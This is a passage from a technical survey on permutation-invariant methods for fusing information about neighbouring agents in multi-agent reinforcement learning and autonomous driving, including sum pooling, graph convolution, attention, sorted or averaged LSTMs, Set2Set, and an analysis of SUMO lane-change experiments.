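At that point $\rho$ receives the same number for a gap of 0 as for a gap of 2. Its output must therefore be wrong by at least 1 in one of the two cases, so its worst-case error is no better than that of a network that always outputs 1. A network given the positions in sorted order needs only one subtraction to compute the gap.

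The gap is also a relation between neighbours, which $\phi$ cannot compute because it processes each car alone. With enough width, $\rho$ can recover both positions from the sum and subtract them, but it has to learn to do so. The 2021 paper reports a conjecture that having to learn this extra step makes such networks hard to train on tasks that depend heavily on relations. A width of $M$ guarantees only that suitable functions exist, and Wagstaff and colleagues expect that a greater width may work better in practice.

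### Injectivity, and a guarantee for driving states

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. For neighbour fusion, inputs count as different only if they differ as sets, since listing the same neighbours in another order should give the same result. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for requiring both invariance and injectivity. Its agents receive radio messages from a changing set of teammates because some transmissions fail. Concatenating the messages is injective but depends on their order. Averaging them ignores order but gives the same result for different sets with the same mean. Encoding each message and adding the codes can achieve both properties if the number of possible messages is finite, as it is when a computer stores them with limited precision.

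The paper seeks injectivity because information lost at this stage is unavailable when the agent chooses its action. But good decisions don't always require injectivity. Many different scenes have the same best action, so an ideal policy discards most of the details at some point. Merging scenes does harm when they require different actions, and injectivity is a cautious way to prevent that when nobody knows in advance which details matter. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

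Duan and colleagues offer such a guarantee for driving. Their method, Encoding Sum and Concatenation, sums a learned code for each surrounding car and concatenates the result with the data on the ego car and the road. They state that the sum can be injective if its width is at least $N d + 1$, where $N$ is the maximum number of cars and $d$ is the number of features per car. For 20 cars with five features each, this width is 101. In their proof, the encoder $\phi$ outputs the first $N$ powers of each scaled feature and a constant 1. The powers are meant to identify the cars, and the sum of the 1s counts them.

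The proof works when each car has one feature, but not when it has several. It takes the powers of each feature separately, so the sums determine the distances and the speeds but not which speed goes with which distance. For example, two cars behind the ego car might each be described by (distance, speed) in arbitrary units. In {(1, 2), (3, 4)} the faster car is further away, and in {(1, 4), (3, 2)} it is closer. Both scenes have distances 1 and 3 and speeds 2 and 4, so every sum of powers is the same, although changing lanes might be safe in only one of them.

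Adding the product of distance and speed to the code separates the two scenes, because the products sum to 14 in the first and 10 in the second. A trained $\phi$ can learn such combinations because it receives all of a car's features together. The method can therefore still work, but the proof doesn't establish that 101 entries are enough for 20 cars with five features. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that training may produce an encoding that isn't injective, but note that the resulting policy can still be close to the desired one.

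### From one summary to an output for every agent

Pooling produces one summary of the whole set, but a fleet controller needs an output for each car. Zaheer and colleagues worked out which standard network layers are permutation-equivariant. If each of $n$ agents has one number, a layer multiplies the list of numbers by an $n \times n$ table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. The layer is equivariant exactly when all the weights on the table's diagonal are equal to one another and all the weights off the diagonal are equal to one another. Each agent's new value then combines its own old value with the sum of all the agents' old values, so the layer treats all pairs of agents alike.

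Graph convolution allows the weights to differ between pairs, but takes the differences from the adjacency matrix. Let $H$ hold one agent's vector in each row, and let $G$ be the adjacency matrix. The most common version computes

$$H' = g(\hat{G} H W), \qquad \hat{G} = D^{-1/2}(G+I)D^{-1/2}.$$

Here the identity matrix $I$ links each agent to itself, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds each agent's number of links, including that one. All agents share the learned weight matrix $W$, and $g$ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry. An agent with $d_i$ links receives the vectors of the agents it is linked to, each divided by $\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_j$ is the other agent's number of links. This division, or normalisation, keeps the values from growing with the number of links.

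Suppose the ego car has feature 2 and is linked to two neighbours with features 1 and 3, which are not linked to each other. Counting the links to themselves, the ego car has three links and each neighbour has two. Before the learned weights and $g$, the ego car's new value is

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{6}} + \frac{3}{\sqrt{6}} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{4}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 2.30.$$

Listing the neighbours as [3, 1] only swaps the last two terms. The neighbours' own new values are 1.32 and 2.32, and these swap places in the output when the neighbours swap places in the list.

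To prove equivariance in general, let $P$ be a matrix that reorders rows. Reordering the agents replaces $H$ with $PH$ and $G$ with $PGP^{\top}$. Each agent keeps its number of links, so $\hat{G}$ becomes $P\hat{G}P^{\top}$. Because $P^{\top}P = I$,

$$g\big(P\hat{G}P^{\top}\,PH\,W\big) = g\big(P\hat{G}HW\big) = P\,g\big(\hat{G}HW\big).$$

The last step works because $g$ acts on each entry separately. Stacking several such layers preserves the property and brings in information from agents several links away. A controller for the ego car then uses only that car's row, which is invariant to the order of the neighbours. A critic can pool all the rows.

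### The adjacency matrix must follow the list

The proof depends on replacing $G$ with $PGP^{\top}$. Suppose the program in the example lists the cars as [1, ego, 3] but keeps the matrix for [ego, 1, 3]. The layer then gives the car with feature 1 two neighbours and links the ego car only to that car. The ego car's value becomes $2/2 + 1/\sqrt{6} = 1.41$ instead of 2.30, and it contains no information about the more dangerous car.

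The program can skip reordering the matrix only when every agent is linked to every other, because the matrix is then the same in any order. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* accordingly describes a graph-convolution critic as invariant on a fully connected graph, but not on all graphs. On a fully connected graph, though, the normalisation above makes every entry of $\hat{G}$ equal to $1/n$, so every agent receives the same mean. Cars with features 2, 1 and 3 would all get 2. The layer would be equivariant, but the network couldn't tell the cars apart unless another part of it kept each car's own vector.

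Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Foresight of Graph Reinforcement Learning*, use the same substitution to prove equivariance for a more general family of graph convolutions. They then say that equivariance breaks when agents appear, disappear or move, because no reordering turns the old graph into the new one. But equivariance compares different orderings of the agents in a single scene, so it still holds for the scenes before and after such a change.

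The adjacency matrix can also contain information that a plain list lacks, such as which cars can reach each other by radio. If the links depend only on distance, the positions already determine them, but with the matrix the network doesn't have to compute them.

Graph convolution has the same weakness as sum pooling. If the ego car's neighbours have features 2 and 2 instead of 1 and 3, its new value is again 2.30. Encoding each car's vector with a nonlinear network first can prevent this, as the squares did for the sum.

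### Attention

Graph convolution fixes the weight of each link by counting links. Attention computes the weights from the agents' vectors, so that the network can give more weight to a fast car approaching from behind than to a distant lorry. Lee, Jung and Seo (2023), in *Imagination-Augmented Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interactive Autonomous Driving*, give the formula for self-attention as

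$$Y = \operatorname{softmax}(QK^{\top})\,V, \qquad Q = XW_Q,\quad K = XW_K,\quad V = XW_V.$$

Each row of $X$ is one agent's vector, and the three $W$ matrices hold learned weights. The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are called queries, keys and values. Multiplying one agent's query by another's key gives a score for how relevant the second agent is to the first. Softmax replaces each score with its exponential and divides by the row's total, so that each agent's weights are positive and add up to 1. Each agent's output is the weighted average of the values.

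Reordering the agents turns $Q$, $K$ and $V$ into $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$. The table of scores becomes $P\,QK^{\top}P^{\top}$, which has the same entries with its rows and columns reordered. Softmax works on one row at a time and its total ignores order, so it reorders in the same way:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(P\,QK^{\top}P^{\top}\big)\,PV = P\operatorname{softmax}\big(QK^{\top}\big)P^{\top}PV = P\operatorname{softmax}\big(QK^{\top}\big)V.$$

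Self-attention is therefore equivariant. To choose an action for a single car, a network needs only the ego car's query $q$. Its output is

$$y = \frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}\,v_j}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}},$$

which is one sum over the neighbours divided by another, and so is invariant to their order. This is a case of the form $\rho(\sum_j \phi(x_j))$, in which $\phi$ outputs the terms of both sums and $\rho$ divides. The driving policy of Lee and colleagues likewise uses an invariant form of attention that gives priority to the ego car.

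In the simplest case, the query is 1 and each neighbour's key and value both equal its risk score. For {1, 3} the weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the output is 2.76. For {2, 2} the output is 2, so attention distinguishes two scenes that have the same mean. But {1, 1, 3, 3} also gives 2.76, because the weights must add up to 1, so each car's weight is halved. Like the mean, this kind of attention loses the number of neighbours unless the network receives the count separately or includes the ego car's own vector in the average.

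When every agent has a query, attention compares agents in pairs, so the output for agent A can depend directly on how A and B relate. Wagstaff and colleagues regard this as a compromise, because comparing pairs makes relations easier to learn but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of agents. Shen and colleagues reduce the computation by applying attention only between linked agents. Their weights can also differ by direction, so a car may give much weight to the car ahead but receive little in return.

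### How embeddings bring order back

Language models use attention for text, where order matters, so their designers give the network position information, often by adding a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each input according to its place in the list. If the embeddings form a matrix $E$, the network receives $X + E$ for the original list and $PX + E$ for the reordered one. Equivariance would require $P(X + E)$, which equals $PX + E$ for every reordering only if all the embeddings are equal.

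In the example with risk scores, suppose the position embedding is 0 for the first place and 1 for the second. The list [1, 3] then becomes [1, 4] and gives an output of 3.86, while [3, 1] becomes [3, 2] and gives 2.73. A driving policy that uses a standard language architecture without removing its position embeddings is therefore order-sensitive.

An identity embedding acts as one more feature of an agent and moves with it when the list is reordered, so the output is the same for every listing. However, it breaks the symmetry between agents that are otherwise alike. Suppose car A has embedding 0 and car B has embedding 1. If A's score is 1 and B's is 3, the output is 3.86 in either listing. If the cars trade places on the road, so that A's score is 3 and B's is 1, the output is 2.73, although the ego car faces the same danger. Designers sometimes want this dependence on identity, for example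 when identical teammates must take different actions. But if the program assigns identities by place in the list, they are position embeddings.

### What theory proves about the data saved

*Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization* proves that when agents cooperate for a shared reward and are interchangeable, at least one optimal policy is invariant, and so are the Q-values of any invariant policy. Agents are interchangeable if relabelling them changes neither the reward nor how the situation develops. Restricting the network to invariant functions therefore still allows an optimal policy in this setting, but could exclude the best policy elsewhere.

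The paper also gives formulas for how the number of cases a network has to cover grows with the number of agents. For $N$ agents with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions each, the number grows exponentially without invariance, as $(|S||A|)^N$, but only polynomially in $N$ with it, on the order of $N^{|S|}$, provided that there are more agents than states. For 20 agents with three states and two actions each, these expressions come to about 3.7 quadrillion and 8,000, though they are growth rates and not exact counts.

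A car in traffic is in the opposite situation, with few neighbours and a great many possible states. With six neighbours, invariance reduces the number of cases by at most the factor of 720 from the counting argument. That leaves far too many to learn one by one, so the network must still generalise from similar scenes.

The main theorem is about training a policy and a critic that each apply the same small network to every other agent and average the results. After $K$ rounds of training, the best policy found so far falls short of the optimal reward by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The data required doesn't grow with the number of agents, which is how the paper addresses the exponential growth described above.

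The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the critic's network can represent the true Q-values, and that the agents' states are independent samples from one distribution. It also requires the number of agents to grow as $K^3$ and the width of the policy network as $K^6$, where $K$ is the number of rounds. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many rounds, and therefore about 64 times as many agents and a policy network about 4,096 times as wide. More agents help because their average is a better estimate of the whole population, which determines the best action in this model. A motorway car with six neighbours that react to one another does not satisfy these conditions.

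Such a population model can become accurate slowly as the number of players grows. For games in which all players are alike, *Large-Scale Multi-Agent Deep FBSDEs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites an error that shrinks as $N^{-1/(d+4)}$, where $N$ is the number of players and $d$ is the number of variables in each player's state. With two variables for position and two for velocity, halving the error takes 256 times as many players. The paper therefore works with a finite number of players. Its invariant representation of the other players cut computing time and memory about tenfold and allowed simulations of up to 3,000 players, compared with 100 in earlier work. This saving in computation is separate from any saving in experience.

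The convergence theorem gives an upper limit for one invariant method, so it also does not prove that an order-sensitive network needs more data. Proving that would require a lower limit for the alternatives as well, showing that an LSTM, for example, cannot learn from the same amount of experience.

Duan and colleagues trained networks to imitate six invented invariant functions of up to 20 cars, using a million examples for each test. With the number of cars fixed, the average error of their sum-pooling network was 67.5% lower than that of a network that received the cars as an unsorted list. Sorting the list also removes any effect of the original order, but it reduced the error by only 20.7%. Most of the improvement from pooling therefore came from something other than invariance. One likely source is that the pooling network applies the same weights to every car, so what it learns about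 one place in the list holds for all the others. The functions also favoured pooling, since each one applies the same formulas to every car and then combines the results with operations such as the mean or the maximum.

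## Recurrent networks made less dependent on order

Pooling encodes each neighbour separately, so later layers must compute how the neighbours relate to one another. One reason to keep using a recurrent network is that it already holds information about earlier neighbours when it reads the next one. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues give an extreme example, the parity function, which is 1 if a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A recurrent network with three hidden neurons can compute parity for lists of any length by flipping a stored value each time it reads a one. Its output doesn't depend on the order of the list, because parity doesn't. A sum-pooling network needs more neurons to compute parity as the lists get longer.

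Training often fails to find such solutions, so researchers have developed several ways to make recurrent networks less dependent on order. Some make the complete system exactly invariant, while others make it only approximately invariant, or invariant on average over random orders. The methods vary widely in how much computation they need.

### Sorting by a fixed rule

Sorting takes the least computation, because the LSTM still reads the list only once. Sorting by distance, as Everett and colleagues do, makes the complete system exactly invariant to the order in which neighbours are listed, except when neighbours are equally distant. Lexicographic sorting can break most of these ties by comparing a second feature, then a third, and so on. Only neighbours with identical vectors remain tied, and swapping them does not change the LSTM's input.

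The drawback is that the output jumps when two neighbours change rank. Suppose a neighbour with feature 1 is 10.0 m away and another with feature 3 is 10.1 m away. With the closest neighbour last, the reduced LSTM (forget gate fixed at 0.5) outputs 2.5. If the second neighbour moves 20 cm closer, the output rises to 3.5, and a car that brakes when the output exceeds 3 starts braking. If the distance measurements fluctuate by that much, the car may alternate between braking and not braking.

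The output jumps most when the neighbours that swap are at the end of the list. If the LSTM reads four more neighbours after them, the difference of 1 shrinks to $0.5^4$, or about 0.06. So if the closest neighbour is last, the largest jump occurs when the two closest cars swap ranks.

Using only the nearest neighbour causes a similar problem. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), each robot's observation includes the relative position and velocity of only the nearest other robot. When a different robot becomes the nearest, its data replace the previous robot's all at once.

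No cleverer sorting rule can avoid jumps in general. With a single feature there is no problem, because two neighbours swap ranks only when their values are equal. With two or more features, Wagstaff and colleagues show that jumps are unavoidable:

1. Plot two neighbours as points, for example with distance on one axis and speed on the other.
2. Rotate the pair smoothly by 180 degrees around its midpoint. Each point ends where the other began, so the set is the same as at the start.
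3. The rule must therefore produce the same list at the end as at the start, which means that the point listed first has changed during the rotation.
4. The two points stay a constant distance apart, so the first entry in the list jumps at the moment of the change.

When the list jumps, an order-sensitive network's output may jump too, unless the network happens to treat both lists alike. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) also argues that discontinuous sorting rules can make a network generalise poorly. Lexicographic sorting works worst when all the items have the same value in the first feature, because tiny changes in that feature can then rearrange the whole list. An example would be a line of cars at nearly equal distances from the ego car.

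The sorting rule also has to suit the task. Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2018), in *Janossy Pooling*, warn that sorting by one feature can give poor predictions if the answer depends on the order of another feature. They cite an earlier experiment on graphs in which sorting neighbours by a measure of their importance gave lower accuracy than a random order. Sorting is still practical because any ordinary network can process the result, as *LexiCan* (2026) notes for methods of this kind.

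### Training on random orders

The program can also shuffle the neighbours each time instead of choosing an order. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) did this in one version of GraphSAGE, a method for classifying the nodes of a graph, which they introduced in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*. GraphSAGE samples a fixed number of each node's neighbours and combines their vectors, in this version with an LSTM that reads them in random order. It then concatenates the result with the node's own vector and passes it through a learned layer. GraphSAGE does all this twice, so that a node can also receive information from its neighbours' neighbours.

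The researchers compared this version with two pooling methods, one that took the mean of the neighbours' vectors and another that passed each vector through a small network and then took the maximum. The tasks were to identify the subject of a scientific paper, the forum in which a Reddit post appeared, and the functions of a protein. The table gives F1 scores for the versions trained with labelled examples. An F1 score combines missed and false identifications into one number, which is at most 1.

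| Fusion method | Papers | Reddit posts | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.820 | 0.950 | 0.598 |
| Maximum after a small network | 0.839 | 0.948 | 0.600 |
| LSTM on random orders | 0.832 | 0.954 | 0.612 |

Hamilton and colleagues also trained each version without labels, which gave six comparisons in all. The LSTM and maximum pooling did not differ significantly (p = 0.46), although six comparisons could reveal only a fairly consistent difference. The LSTM was about half as fast as maximum pooling. It did well despite being sensitive to order, but its ability to relate neighbours to one another gave it no clear advantage over maximum pooling.

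Shuffling makes the output invariant only on average. The original order of the list no longer affects the probability of each output, but the output still depends on the particular shuffle. In the two-neighbour example, the output is 3.5 or 2.5 with equal probability, so the car may or may not brake in the same scene. Murphy and colleagues point out that GraphSAGE draws only one order for each neighbourhood at test time.

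However, training pushes the outputs for different orders closer together. Suppose the correct output for the example is 3 and training minimises the squared error. The outputs 3.5 and 2.5 average to 3, but each is wrong by 0.5, so the average squared error is 0.25. In general, the average squared error over all orders is the squared error of the average output plus the variance between orders. Training on random orders therefore penalises order sensitivity without a separate term for it. Murphy and colleagues show that other common measures of error have a similar effect, but they note that the network remains order-sensitive after any finite amount of training.

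### Averaging over orders

*Janossy Pooling* goes further by averaging an order-sensitive network's outputs over every order. If $g$ is the network, the averaged output is

$$\bar g(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma} g(x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(n)}).$$

Reordering the input only rearranges the terms of the sum, so the result is exactly invariant for any $g$. In the example, the outputs for the two orders average to $(3.5 + 2.5)/2 = 3.0$. This average stays the same when the two neighbours swap ranks by distance, so the jump disappears.

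Averaging over all orders can remove useful information along with the order. The reduced LSTM's average output is 3.0 both for neighbours with features 1 and 3 and for two neighbours with feature 2. Because its update only multiplies and adds, its average is a multiple of the plain sum, which also cannot distinguish these two sets. The small LSTM with all its gates can distinguish them, with an average of 0.83 for {1, 3} and 0.87 for {2, 2}. The benefit of averaging a recurrent network therefore comes from its nonlinear parts, which can respond to combinations of neighbours.

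Each decision requires 720 passes through the network with six neighbours and about 3.6 million with ten. One version that needs less computation applies $g$ only to ordered groups of $k$ neighbours and averages over all such groups, which is still exactly invariant. With six neighbours, pairs require 30 evaluations. Groups of one give the kind of pooling that Zaheer and colleagues studied, while pairs let the network compare two cars directly.

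The other version that requires less computation trains on one random order at a time and averages the outputs for a sample of orders at test time. This average is invariant only in expectation, and its random variation shrinks slowly as more orders are sampled. In the two-neighbour example, the output for one random order typically differs from the average over both orders by 0.5. Averaging 25 independently drawn orders reduces this difference to 0.1.

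Murphy and colleagues compared these versions on arithmetic tasks, including finding the difference between the largest and smallest of five integers. With only a linear layer after the pooling step, pooling single numbers gave the right answer 4% of the time, pooling pairs 9%, and pooling groups of three 21%. A GRU trained on random orders reached 98% with one order at test time and 99% with 20, so training had already removed most of the order sensitivity that mattered for this task. But adding a hidden layer of 100 neurons after the pooling step raised the accuracy of single-number pooling to 97%. Large enough layers after pooling could therefore compute the relations between the numbers.

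On the protein task, averaging over three test orders instead of one made an LSTM slightly more accurate, and using seven added little more. The best LSTM scored 0.757, compared with 0.767 for mean pooling.

### Averaging a few chosen orders

An equally weighted average of a continuous network's outputs over different input orders is guaranteed to be continuous only if it includes all $n!$ orders of the $n$ items. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) prove this for items with two or more features in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*. They also show that unequal weights can make the average continuous with far fewer orders.

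One method sorts the items by several criteria, each a fixed weighted sum of the items' features, runs the network once on each sorted list, and takes a weighted average of the outputs. Each order's weight is proportional to the smallest gap between any two items under its criterion. As two items get close to swapping ranks, that gap approaches zero, so the order has no weight at the moment it changes.

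In the example, the program could sort once by distance and once by feature. Just before the swap, the order by distance gives 2.5 with a gap of 0.1, and the order by feature, smallest first, gives 3.5 with a gap of 2. The weighted average is

$$\frac{0.1\times2.5+2\times3.5}{2.1}\approx3.45.$$

As the distances become equal, it rises smoothly to 3.5 and stays there after the swap. If no two items are identical, $(n-1)d$ suitable criteria are enough for $n$ items with $d$ features each. Six neighbours with four features each would need 20 passes instead of 720.

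Dym and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten digits, each represented as 100 points in random order. The classifier was an ordinary feedforward network whose input was the points' concatenated coordinates.

| Treatment of order | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 25.5% |
| Sorting by horizontal position | 85.6% |
| Equal average of 25 random orders | 22.6% |
| Weighted average of 25 chosen orders | 88.4% or 88.7%, depending on the weighting |

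Removing the jumps improved on plain sorting by about three percentage points. But the weighted methods reached only 75.5% and 74.2% when they used a single chosen order at test time, so the gain required many passes.

Random orders worked well in the arithmetic tasks but failed on the digits, probably for two reasons. One hundred points have vastly more possible orders than five integers, and the feedforward network used on the digits had separate weights for each place in the list, while a recurrent network uses the same weights throughout. An LSTM with six neighbours resembles the arithmetic tasks in both respects, so the failure on digits is weak evidence against random orders in traffic.

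### Training against the worst order

A random sample may miss the orders that cause the largest errors. Roy, De and Chakrabarti (2021) therefore trained an LSTM on deliberately bad orders in *Adversarial Permutation Guided Node Representations for Link Prediction*. Their system, PermGNN, predicts which members of a social network will become connected, using the LSTM to process each member's neighbours. Training alternates between improving the predictions for the current orders and updating a second network, the adversary, to find orders that make the predictions worse.

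Gradient-based training can't adjust an order directly, because a list either has two items swapped or doesn't. The adversary instead outputs a table of non-negative weights in which every row and column adds up to approximately 1. For two neighbours, it might be

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.2\\2.8\end{pmatrix},$$

which is close to the order [1, 3] but slightly mixed with [3, 1]. Small changes to the weights move the input gradually from one order towards the other.

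After training, the LSTM can read the neighbours once in any order, so PermGNN needs no more computation at run time than an ordinary LSTM. Its invariance is only approximate, since the adversary may not find the worst order and the LSTM may not fully adapt to the orders it does find. The penalty of Cohen-Karlik and colleagues also adds computation only during training and gives approximate invariance.

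Roy and colleagues tested this by changing the order of the neighbours after training. The error of an LSTM trained on one fixed order rose steeply as the new order differed more from the original. PermGNN's error stayed roughly stable, but so did that of an LSTM trained on several sampled orders. The adversary's main advantage over sampling was speed: PermGNN trained more than 15 times faster on Twitter data and more than 4.5 times faster on Google+ data. The test measured total error on the training data, which can remain stable even if the outputs for a few members change considerably.

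### Reading a set by attention

Vinyals and colleagues keep the LSTM but change what it reads. In their design, usually called Set2Set, a small network first encodes each neighbour separately as a vector $m_j$. The LSTM then goes through a fixed number of rounds of attention over all these vectors:

$$\begin{aligned}
q_t &= \mathrm{LSTM}(q_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\\
a_{j,t} &= \frac{e^{m_j\cdot q_t}}{\sum_i e^{m_i\cdot q_t}}\\
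r_t &= \sum_j a_{j,t}\,m_j
\end{aligned}$$

In round $t$, the LSTM produces a query $q_t$, attention computes a weight for each neighbour, and the weighted average $r_t$ helps determine the next query. The first query doesn't depend on the order of the neighbours, and each $r_t$ is a sum over all of them, so later queries don't depend on the order either. The output is therefore exactly invariant to order and doesn't jump when neighbours change rank.

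Extra rounds of attention can separate sets of neighbours that the first round does not, as a simplified version shows. Let each $m_j$ be the neighbour's feature, the first query be 0, and the second query equal the first result. For {1, 3}, the first round gives equal weights and a result of 2, and the second gives weights of 0.02 and 0.98 and a result of 2.96. For {2, 2}, both rounds give 2. Extra rounds still can't recover the number of neighbours, which a single round also loses.

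With six neighbours and five rounds, Set2Set computes 30 attention weights and takes five LSTM steps. This requires far less computation than averaging over 720 orders, although the rounds must run one after another.

Vinyals and colleagues give several examples in which input order affected how well a recurrent network learned. Reversing English sentences improved their translation into French by 5.0 points on a standard scale. When a network had to find the outline of a set of points, sorting the points by angle, which does part of the calculation in advance, raised accuracy by up to ten percentage points. Because the network in each case was trained on the new order, these results show that some orders are easier to learn from. They do not measure how much a trained network's output changes when its input is shuffled.

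Set2Set was tested on sorting random numbers, against an LSTM that read them one at a time. The two networks differed only in how they read the input. With ten numbers, the LSTM sorted the whole list correctly in 8% of cases, compared with 14% for Set2Set with one round and 19% with ten. An extra attention step in the output part raised the LSTM's score to 28%, a larger gain than replacing the LSTM with Set2Set. With that step, Set2Set reached 57% with five rounds and 50% with ten. Direct access to the individual numbers was therefore important in itself, and Set2Set's lead can't be attributed to invariance alone.

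### Use in reinforcement learning

The robot navigation method of Everett and colleagues established sorting followed by an LSTM as an approach in multi-agent reinforcement learning. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025), a survey, still includes this family of methods, under the name CADRL, among its representative approaches, and describes the LSTM as handling a changing number of agents and retaining important past information. In Everett and colleagues' version, however, the LSTM starts from zero at each decision, so it retains information about neighbours earlier in the list, not about earlier moments.

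Some reinforcement-learning systems, including some for simulated driving, have also used Set2Set. In *DADI* (2019), it combines the data an agent has collected so far, and the result helps a policy network choose what to collect next. The set contains pieces of data rather than neighbouring agents, but the policy likewise has to handle a varying number of inputs in no particular order.

The original tests of GraphSAGE's LSTM, Janossy pooling and PermGNN used fixed datasets, where a prediction doesn't affect the next input. In reinforcement learning, an action changes what the agent observes next. For example, if a random ordering of its neighbours makes a car brake, the car will be further from them at the next decision, so one order-dependent output can alter the rest of the drive.

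## Driving simulations that swap one fusion method for another

In a driving simulator, each decision changes the traffic that the car meets next, so researchers can measure how a fusion method affects a whole drive. Dong and colleagues attributed their LSTM's weaker results to order sensitivity, but their experiment is also consistent with several other explanations.

### Graph convolution against an LSTM

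The experiment uses SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, to model a three-lane road 500 metres long with exits after 200 and 400 metres. Connected automated vehicles share the road with human-driven ones, which follow SUMO's built-in rules. Half of the automated vehicles must leave at the first exit and half at the second. At each step, a central unit sends every automated vehicle a command to change lanes to the left, change lanes to the right or stay in its lane, while a standard car-following model sets its speed.

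The vehicles have to cooperate because they all exit from the same lane. If a vehicle bound for the second exit moves into that lane too early, it blocks vehicles that need the first exit. The reward therefore depends on being in the right lane at the right time. It also includes a speed term and penalties for collisions and lane changes.

In the Graphic Convolution Q network (GCQ), a small network encodes each vehicle's speed, position, lane and intended exit. A graph-convolution layer combines the codes of linked vehicles, and a final network outputs Q-values for the automated ones. The adjacency matrix links every automated vehicle to all the others and to the human-driven vehicles near it, and links human-driven vehicles that are near the same automated vehicle. The comparison system replaces the graph-convolution layer with an LSTM, which reads all the vehicles as one sequence. GCQ has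 6,732 learned weights and the LSTM system has 11,331.

Both systems trained with 0.2 human-driven vehicles entering the road per second. Dong and colleagues then tested them at five inflow rates, with ten episodes at each. The spread in the table is the standard deviation between episodes.

| Human-driven vehicles per second | GCQ mean | LSTM mean | GCQ spread | LSTM spread | GCQ median | LSTM median |
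|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,522 | 2,076 | 492 | 1,506 | 3,510 | 2,360 |
| 0.2 | 3,538 | 2,681 | 1,122 | 2,340 | 3,636 | 3,888 |
| 0.3 | 3,703 | 3,200 | 628 | 480 | 3,729 | 3,140 |
| 0.4 | 2,595 | 2,401 | 1,815 | 1,762 | 3,289 | 2,952 |
| 0.5 | 4,152 | 827 | 447 | 1,920 | 4,154 | 1,069 |

GCQ had a higher mean than the LSTM network at every inflow. Both networks did far better than SUMO's own lane-changing rules, which averaged between −6,763 and −10,040. Dong and colleagues write that GCQ decides more consistently, while the LSTM sometimes fails to guide vehicles correctly. They attribute the failures to order sensitivity and recommend permutation-invariant models for combining information.

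The results are more mixed when separated by inflow. At an inflow of 0.2, the only one used in training, the LSTM had a higher median than GCQ. The LSTM's mean was about 1,200 below its median, so a few very bad episodes must have pulled it down. The LSTM also had the smaller spread at 0.3 and 0.4, so GCQ was more consistent at only three of the five inflows.

Ten episodes are also few for rewards that vary this much. The standard error of the gap between the means, which is the amount the gap typically varies by chance, can be calculated from the published spreads. The gap is about five standard errors at an inflow of 0.5, three at 0.1 and two at 0.3, but only about one at 0.2 and a quarter of one at 0.4. These figures cover only the variation between test episodes. Retraining the same network from different starting weights can also change its reward, and Dong and colleagues do not state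 how many times they trained each system.

More than half of the total gap comes from the densest traffic. The gap shrinks from 1,446 at an inflow of 0.1 to 857, 502 and 194 as the inflow rises to 0.4, then jumps to 3,326 at 0.5. If order sensitivity were the main cause, we might expect the gap to widen steadily, because more vehicles can be listed in more orders. The jump could instead mean that this particular LSTM performed poorly on lists much longer than those it was trained on.

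### Other explanations for the LSTM's lower reward

Dong and colleagues do not report testing the trained LSTM with the vehicles reordered, so it is unknown how much their order affects its output. They also do not say how the program ordered the vehicles. If it sorted them by position along the road, for example, the LSTM would rarely have received the same scene in two different orders.

The adjacency matrix gave GCQ information about which vehicles were close together, which the LSTM had to infer by comparing their positions as it read the list. Each position is a fraction of the road's length, so vehicles at 0.40 and 0.44 are 20 metres apart, and those at 0.40 and 0.80 are 200 metres apart. In GCQ, the links already separate nearby human-driven vehicles from distant ones.

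The LSTM system may also have lacked information about some vehicles altogether, because a one-way LSTM chooses each vehicle's action without regard to the vehicles later in the list. Dong and colleagues do not state whether their LSTM ran in one direction or both, but the number of weights suggests one. A one-way LSTM with 32 inputs and 32 units has

$$4 \times (32 \times 32 + 32 \times 32 + 32) = 8{,}320$$

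weights. Adding one layer of 32 neurons to encode the eight vehicle features (288 weights) and the final network that they describe (2,691) gives 11,299, only 32 fewer than the reported total. Running an LSTM of this size in both directions would take 16,640 weights, more than the whole system had.

If the LSTM ran in only one direction, the number of vehicle pairs it omitted grew with traffic, from 15 with six vehicles to 66 with twelve. These omissions could have contributed to the collapse at the highest inflow as easily as order sensitivity could.

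Other comparisons could separate these explanations. Reordering the list given to the trained LSTM, as Hart and Knoll did with another driving policy, would measure its order sensitivity directly. A two-way LSTM would supply the missing information but remain order-sensitive. A pooling network without an adjacency matrix would be invariant but receive no information about links. If the two-way LSTM closed most of the gap, missing information would be the more likely cause. If only the pooling network closed it, order sensitivity would be a stronger candidate, although pooling also changes how easily a network learns.

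### Four methods that all ignore list order

Huegle and colleagues compared pooling with three other methods in 2019. They also used SUMO, with a single learning car on a one-kilometre circular motorway with three lanes. Every two seconds the car chose whether to change lanes, and it earned more reward the closer it stayed to its desired speed. A separate safety module blocked dangerous lane changes, so the scores mostly measure how well the car avoided getting stuck behind slower traffic.

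All four systems learned from the same 500,000 steps, recorded from a car that changed lanes at random whenever it could, so none could gain an advantage by collecting better experience. For each system, Huegle and colleagues tried 20 random configurations of the input layers and trained the chosen design ten times. They then tested every trained network on the same scenarios, 20 for each number of cars on the road.

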